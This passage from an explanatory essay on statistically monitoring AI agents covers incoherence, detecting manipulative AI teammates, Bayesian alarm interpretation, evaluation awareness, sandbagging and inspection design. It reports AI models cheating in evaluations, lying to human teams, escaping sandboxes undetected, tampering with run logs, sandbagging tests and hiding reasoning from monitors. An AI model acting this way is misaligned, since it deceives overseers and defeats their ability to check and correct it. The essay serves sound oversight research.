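| B | 980, 1,020, 980, 1,020 | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| C | 1,000, 1,040, 1,000, 1,040 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B have the same average squared error, but only A has a tendency to overpay.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, on every task and with every advanced model they studied. The effect of model size varied by experiment, though in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They expect that when future systems fail on long tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents and will less often involve the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

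Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If agent C's squared bias fell from 400 to 100 and its variance from 400 to 200, its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. The remaining bias can also do harm even when most of the error comes from variance.

Low incoherence is evidence of a stable tendency, because errors that go the same way each time must have a common cause. That cause need not be a plan. Agent A, for example, may just have an out-of-date table of repair costs. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs and its invalid arguments all favoured the same conclusion, yet the researchers trace this behaviour to a bias towards finishing the task. Evidence of a plan would have to include steps that make sense only as a means to something else, such as hiding a mistake that the overseer would otherwise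 have found.

High incoherence doesn't rule out a plan either. The agent that botches 3% of its claims at random to imitate an honest one would score high on this measure. So would an agent that cheats only when it thinks nobody is looking, if its guesses about that differ from run to run. An innocent fault can also produce high incoherence. Anthropic's routing bug affected only some requests, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a poor one the next.

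### An AI that helps and then misleads

All these investigations began after somebody had noticed a problem. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, ask whether a language model could detect manipulation by observing a team at work. Their data come from an earlier experiment in which 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the people decided how much weight to give one another and the AI. The AI tried to help for the first ten rounds. For the other fifteen, it tried to do as much damage as possible, choosing when to lie and when to answer correctly to keep the team's trust. Across all teams, it lied in 260 of these 375 rounds.

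The experimenters programmed the switch, so, unlike investigators of real incidents, they know the AI's aim in every round. Musaffar and colleagues cut the games into stretches of ten rounds, five rounds or one round and asked several OpenAI models whether the AI in each stretch was helpful or malicious. Half of the longer stretches were malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Ten rounds | Five rounds |
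|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (82.6% after fine-tuning) |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | |

GPT-4.1-mini gave its reasoning in the ten-round test but not in the five-round one, so its two columns are not strictly comparable.

When judging rounds one at a time, models without fine-tuning (extra training on labelled examples) classified every round as harmless. One wrong answer is weak evidence of bad intent, but the models gave the same result when their instructions told them to look for sabotage. After fine-tuning on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every lie in the games of the remaining 22 teams but wrongly flagged about 18% of the honest rounds, an average of nearly two false alarms in every ten. Musaffar and colleagues therefore added up the flags over each game, much as CUSUM adds up evidence, and got the best accuracy, about 78%,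 with a threshold of three.

These detectors date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. The more serious limitation is that the data contain no benign drift. Every helpful stretch comes from the first ten rounds and every malicious one from the last fifteen. No team had an AI that stayed honest for the whole game, or one that became less accurate for an innocent reason, such as a run of unfamiliar topics. A detector that flagged any decline in the AI's answers would do well in this test, and so might one that picked up on tiredness or shorter conversations among the players. The 82% accuracy therefore measures how well the detector separates a helpful AI from a lying one. It does not measure whether the detector could separate a lying AI from one that was getting worse for an innocent reason.

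The paper is also inconsistent about what the detectors saw. It states that the researchers withheld the correct answers, but the instructions in its appendix include the correct answer in each round's data. If the detectors had the answers, some of their success may have come from counting the AI's mistakes.

The ten-round test also used only 50 stretches, so its 82% accuracy has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points, far wider than the two points or less that the paper gives. Even if the 82% figure is accurate, the detector would be of limited use where manipulation is rare. If one AI in a hundred were misleading its team, and the detector classified manipulators and non-manipulators correctly 82% of the time, only about 4% of the AIs it flagged would be manipulators.

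A fairer test would add teams whose AI stays honest but gets worse from round 11, giving as many wrong answers as the manipulator. The manipulator tends to side with the players who are wrong when the team is divided, and to answer correctly when the whole team is right. An honest AI's mistakes shouldn't follow this pattern, so a detector that could tell the two apart would be detecting something closer to strategy than a falling score.

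## What do the results imply for monitoring strategically capable AI?

The theorems about detection and regret protect an overseer only where their assumptions hold. Six assumptions matter most for AI monitoring.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI monitoring? | What the overseer loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private randomness | Yes, if the overseer draws the sample after the work is done | Low regret against an adaptive adversary |
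| Honestly measured outcomes | Often not | Any limit on real, as opposed to recorded, failures |
| Many repeated rounds | For routine work, but not for rare decisions | The power to detect small changes, and low average regret |
| Bounded loss per round | Not for irreversible actions | Any useful limit on total harm |
| A stable agent between updates | Only partly | A valid baseline, and the guarantees for change detectors |
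| Independent instances | Rarely | The stated false alarm rate |

Private randomness is the easiest to secure. If the overseer picks claims for inspection after the agent has finished them, the agent can't know which ones to be careful with. A staged test lacks this protection, because the agent sees it while working and may recognise that it is artificial, even if the overseer chose it at random.

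Strategically capable models are harder to measure accurately. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage it.

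Routine work provides plenty of rounds, but models are soon replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, is dated 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks later. An office that inspected 500 claims a week and always used the latest version would have made about 5,000 inspections of Mythos 5.1 before switching. That is enough to notice a doubled failure rate, but detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take about 47,000 inspections. An agent's instructions, tools and stored notes can also change between model updates.

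Mistakes come in clusters because copies of one model share weaknesses, and claims handled in one session also share instructions and notes. Suppose the 500 inspected claims come from ten sessions of fifty, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + 49 \times 0.1$, or 5.9, so the 500 inspections carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. With this clustering, an alarm set at twenty failures would sound by chance in roughly 10% of weeks instead of 0.3%.

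### How much an alarm should change the overseer's mind

Suppose that one agent in a hundred is manipulating its overseer, and that a test has a 5% false alarm rate and 60% power, meaning that it catches 60% of manipulators. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are manipulators and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged agent is a manipulator is

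$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{60}{555} \approx 11\%.$$

If 1% of cases involve manipulation, and a test raises an alarm in 60% of those cases and 5% of the others, an alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 12, the ratio of 60% to 5%. Because the odds started at 1 to 99, the probability of manipulation rises only to about 11%. Without an alarm, it falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

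A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, multiplies the odds of manipulation by 12 again if the two tests are independent. This means that a false alarm from one test on an honest agent doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that catching a manipulator with one test doesn't make the other more likely to catch it. Two tests that both respond to a bad winter are not independent. If the second test repeats the first's false alarms 60% of the time and catches 80% of the manipulators that the first catches, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

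| Evidence | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One alarm | 11% |
| The same test run again on the same record | 11% |
| A second alarm from a strongly correlated test | 14% |
| A second alarm from an independent test | 59% |

Common forms of AI monitoring are likely to give correlated results. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Two such reviewers reading the same transcript may both wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent step, especially if they are versions of one model. A customer's confirmation that the payment was correct comes from a different source, so it adds more evidence than a second reviewer would.

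An agent's written reasoning can reveal things its actions don't, but it may be becoming less useful for monitoring. AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

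A test's power can also fall as models improve. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

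### When the model suspects a test

An AI system shows evaluation awareness when it judges, rightly or wrongly, that it may be in a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

The 96% figure is easy to misread. All of these runs really were tests, so the suspicion was correct. Whether it undermines the results depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in real work, and on what difference the suspicion makes to its behaviour. Let $a_T$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test and $a_R$ the share of real tasks in which it does. Let $b_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and $b_0$ the rate when it doesn't. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between tests and real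 work, then

$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (a_T - a_R)(b_0 - b_1).$$

The gap is zero if either factor is zero. The following three invented models all suspect a test in 96% of test runs and misbehave in 1% of them.

| Model | Suspects a test in real work | Misbehaves when suspicious | Misbehaves otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
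| B | 96% | 0% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 25% | 1% | 24% |

Thinking about tests doesn't change Model A's behavior. It does change Model B's, but Model B is as suspicious in real work as in tests, so the test still predicts its conduct. Relying on test results is dangerous only for Model C, but those results alone can't distinguish the three models. In 100 test runs, Model C would be unsuspicious in only about four, and would misbehave in about one of those.

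Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 goes beyond counting how often the model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examined the model's internal states in each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the awareness to one of the model's concrete choices. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

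The card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, as cheema objects. A model might become more careful because it suspects a test, or bolder because it thinks nobody real can be hurt. In the formula, the 43% shows that $b_0$ and $b_1$ may differ, but not which is larger or by how much. It is also not comparable with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts runs in which the model merely considered the possibility.

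According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better after July's incident because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic also reported fewer sandbox escapes for Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), but this result is open to the same doubt because it comes from controlled tests.

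Bad behaviour in a suspected test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. A model that can argue itself into believing that a situation is simulated during a test, as Mythos 5 did, might also do so in real work.

A model's reasoning may not show whether it has recognised a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes white-box research, which examines a model's internal workings, on an earlier Mythos model. That model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

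### Measuring where no test is expected

Researchers can try to measure directly how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in a model and checked whether its behaviour changed. This holds the task fixed, which is a great advantage over comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. But the suppression might also change something else in the model, or leave some of the awareness intact.

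More realistic tests would also help, though there may be a limit to how much. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

The remaining approach is to measure outcomes in real work that the system has no reason to think is a test. An overseer who draws a random sample from last week's finished claims doesn't have to make a test look real, because the claims are real. If the failure rate is 4% in this sample and 1% on staged claims of the same difficulty, the staged test is missing failures, whatever the cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues more broadly that testing before release is necessary, but that the main effort should move to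 staged deployment, live measurement and incident handling.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit model to show why a test that ends on a known date is weak. An agent answers a series of questions, and each answer gets a score for how dangerous it is. If the running total reaches a threshold, the overseer withdraws the agent and it gets nothing. Otherwise it goes on to work unsupervised. The agent is assumed to be misaligned and to value exactly the danger that the test measures.

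In one example, the test has 50 questions and a threshold of 200. The agent's most dangerous option scores 78.4 on average, so an agent that always chose it would usually reach the threshold within about three questions. An agent that stays below the threshold earns less than 200 during the test, then about 78,400 over 1,000 unsupervised rounds. The agent's best policy is therefore to sandbag, or hold back during the test.

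Dyer and colleagues construct a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence by scores alone. Such a test can work because a sandbagging agent may grow more cautious as its total approaches the threshold, while an incapable one has no reason to. But if the unsupervised period is valuable enough, an agent may choose its safest option on every question. Its scores are then independent draws from a fixed distribution, as an incapable agent's might be, and the imitation argument applies. An overseer can weaken the incentive to sandbag by continuing to inspect after release, which leaves no unsupervised period to wait for.

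### What to build into a monitoring system

Auer and Chiang's adversary succeeds by making its change where the player rarely looks, so the overseer should give every case some chance of inspection. Suppose the claims office makes 400 of its 500 weekly inspections where failures seem most likely and draws the other 100 at random from the whole workload. Every claim then has at least a 1% chance of inspection, and the random inspections give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. If targeted inspections find failures in 10% of claims and random ones in 2%, the office finds about eight fewer failures a week than if it targeted all 500. The random inspections alone would take about six weeks to reveal a doubled failure rate. They offer little protection against a single disastrous payment, which they would catch only one time in a hundred.

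The overseer should also log every update to the model and every change in its instructions, tools and inputs. After an alarm, this log can serve as the second line of evidence. Suppose the overseer finds an ordinary cause in the log for 80% of false alarms, and wrongly finds one for 10% of true alarms. Of the 555 flagged agents in the example, 99 honest ones and 54 manipulators would still have unexplained alarms, so the probability of manipulation among them is about 35%. An explained alarm is less worrying but may still be true.

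Logs cost money to store and search, and they may contain customers' private information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one large search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter picked out, and found nothing else as serious. The logs also have to be stored where the agent can't change them. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技, though METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any had succeeded in altering its reasoning.

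An overseer who looks for an innocent explanation only after an alarm will usually find one, so it is better to write down beforehand which drifts are acceptable. The claims office might accept any week when 5% to 15% of claims are complicated, as long as the agent still fails on 11% of those and 1% of the simple ones. The overall failure rate could then range from 1.5% to 2.5% without causing concern, and the office could check the share of complicated claims directly.

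However, the list will be incomplete. A hard winter may push the share of complicated claims to 20% and set off an alarm even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The overseer can add such winters to the list, but should still investigate the current alarm. The office also needs to measure the false alarm rate on realistic drift. If a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20%, the chance that an alarm in the Bayesian example indicates manipulation falls from 11% to 3%.

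Some checks should stay undisclosed, because an agent can prepare for a check if it knows the timing and pass mark. Agents can still be told that checks exist. In Ghosh's experiment, a notice of review reduced cheating, which suggests that general disclosure can improve behaviour. But disclosure can also leave overseers with less evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning.

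Keeping checks secret also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are any good, and a company could use secrecy to hide that it has no checks at all. An independent auditor who sees the full set of checks would reduce this problem, but the checks could then leak from the auditor too. A secret check also becomes less effective with use, because the office eventually has to act on what it finds, which can reveal the check.

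### Responding to harm

An overseer doesn't have to settle the question of intent before acting. Suppose that after an alarm, the office considers having a person approve every large payment for a week. This would cost \$5,000, and it would prevent a loss of \$1 million if the agent is manipulating. The review is worthwhile if

$$\Pr(\text{manipulation}) > \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

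The probability after one alarm is 11%, far above this limit. But the initial 1% was also above it, so the office should have been reviewing these payments before the alarm. For small payments, where the possible loss is \$20,000, the same review would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 25%, so one alarm isn't enough. If an innocent fault could cause the same losses, the case for review is even stronger, because the review would catch those faults too.

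AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring similarly relates potential harm to an agent's access and the stakes of its task, and lists ordinary mistakes among the things monitors should detect. After the July incident, the institute wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations without waiting for an explanation of the model's motives. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made during the pause, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the beginning of October. The pause meant that for about two months the institute learned less about what new models could do.

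Uncertainty itself can justify more caution. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, and its system card attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the recent incidents. Apollo Research (2026) notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, AI developers should leave a safety margin for the limits of their risk assessments.

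Intent still matters when deciding how to respond. Rolling back a faulty update may fix an unintended decline, but if an agent has been disguising its failures, the overseer also has to recheck the work that had seemed fine.

### The case against over-suspicion

In the Bayesian example, 495 of the 555 flagged agents are honest. An office that withdrew every flagged agent would lose about eight honest ones for each manipulator it removed, and would still leave 40 manipulators in place. Repeated testing makes this worse, because a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of flagging an honest agent at least once in a year. Staff who investigate these alarms and keep finding nothing may stop taking them seriously.

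Evaluation awareness makes a subtler mistake tempting. Once an overseer suspects that a model behaves well only because it is being tested, it is easy to count its good behaviour as a further sign of deceit. But then bad results suggest manipulation and good results suggest concealment, and no result could ever clear the model. Probability theory rules this out. The overseer's probability before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, an alarm comes 5.55% of the time and silence 94.45% of the time:

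$$0.0555 \times 10.8\% + 0.9445 \times 0.42\% \approx 1\%.$$

If an alarm raises the probability of manipulation, the absence of an alarm must lower it. Evaluation awareness only makes the reduction smaller. Suppose a manipulator recognises the test nine times in ten and, when it does, behaves exactly as an honest agent would. The power of the test falls from 60% to 10.5%, and a result with no alarm lowers the probability of manipulation from 1% to 0.94% instead of 0.42%. A clean result from a test that the model may have recognised therefore gives almost no reassurance, but it is not evidence of manipulation.

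It is not misconduct for a model to wonder whether it is being tested. In its document on how Claude should behave, which cheema quotes, Anthropic permits Claude to voice that suspicion and asks it to act as if the consequences may be real. Training a model not to voice such suspicions might only make them harder to see.
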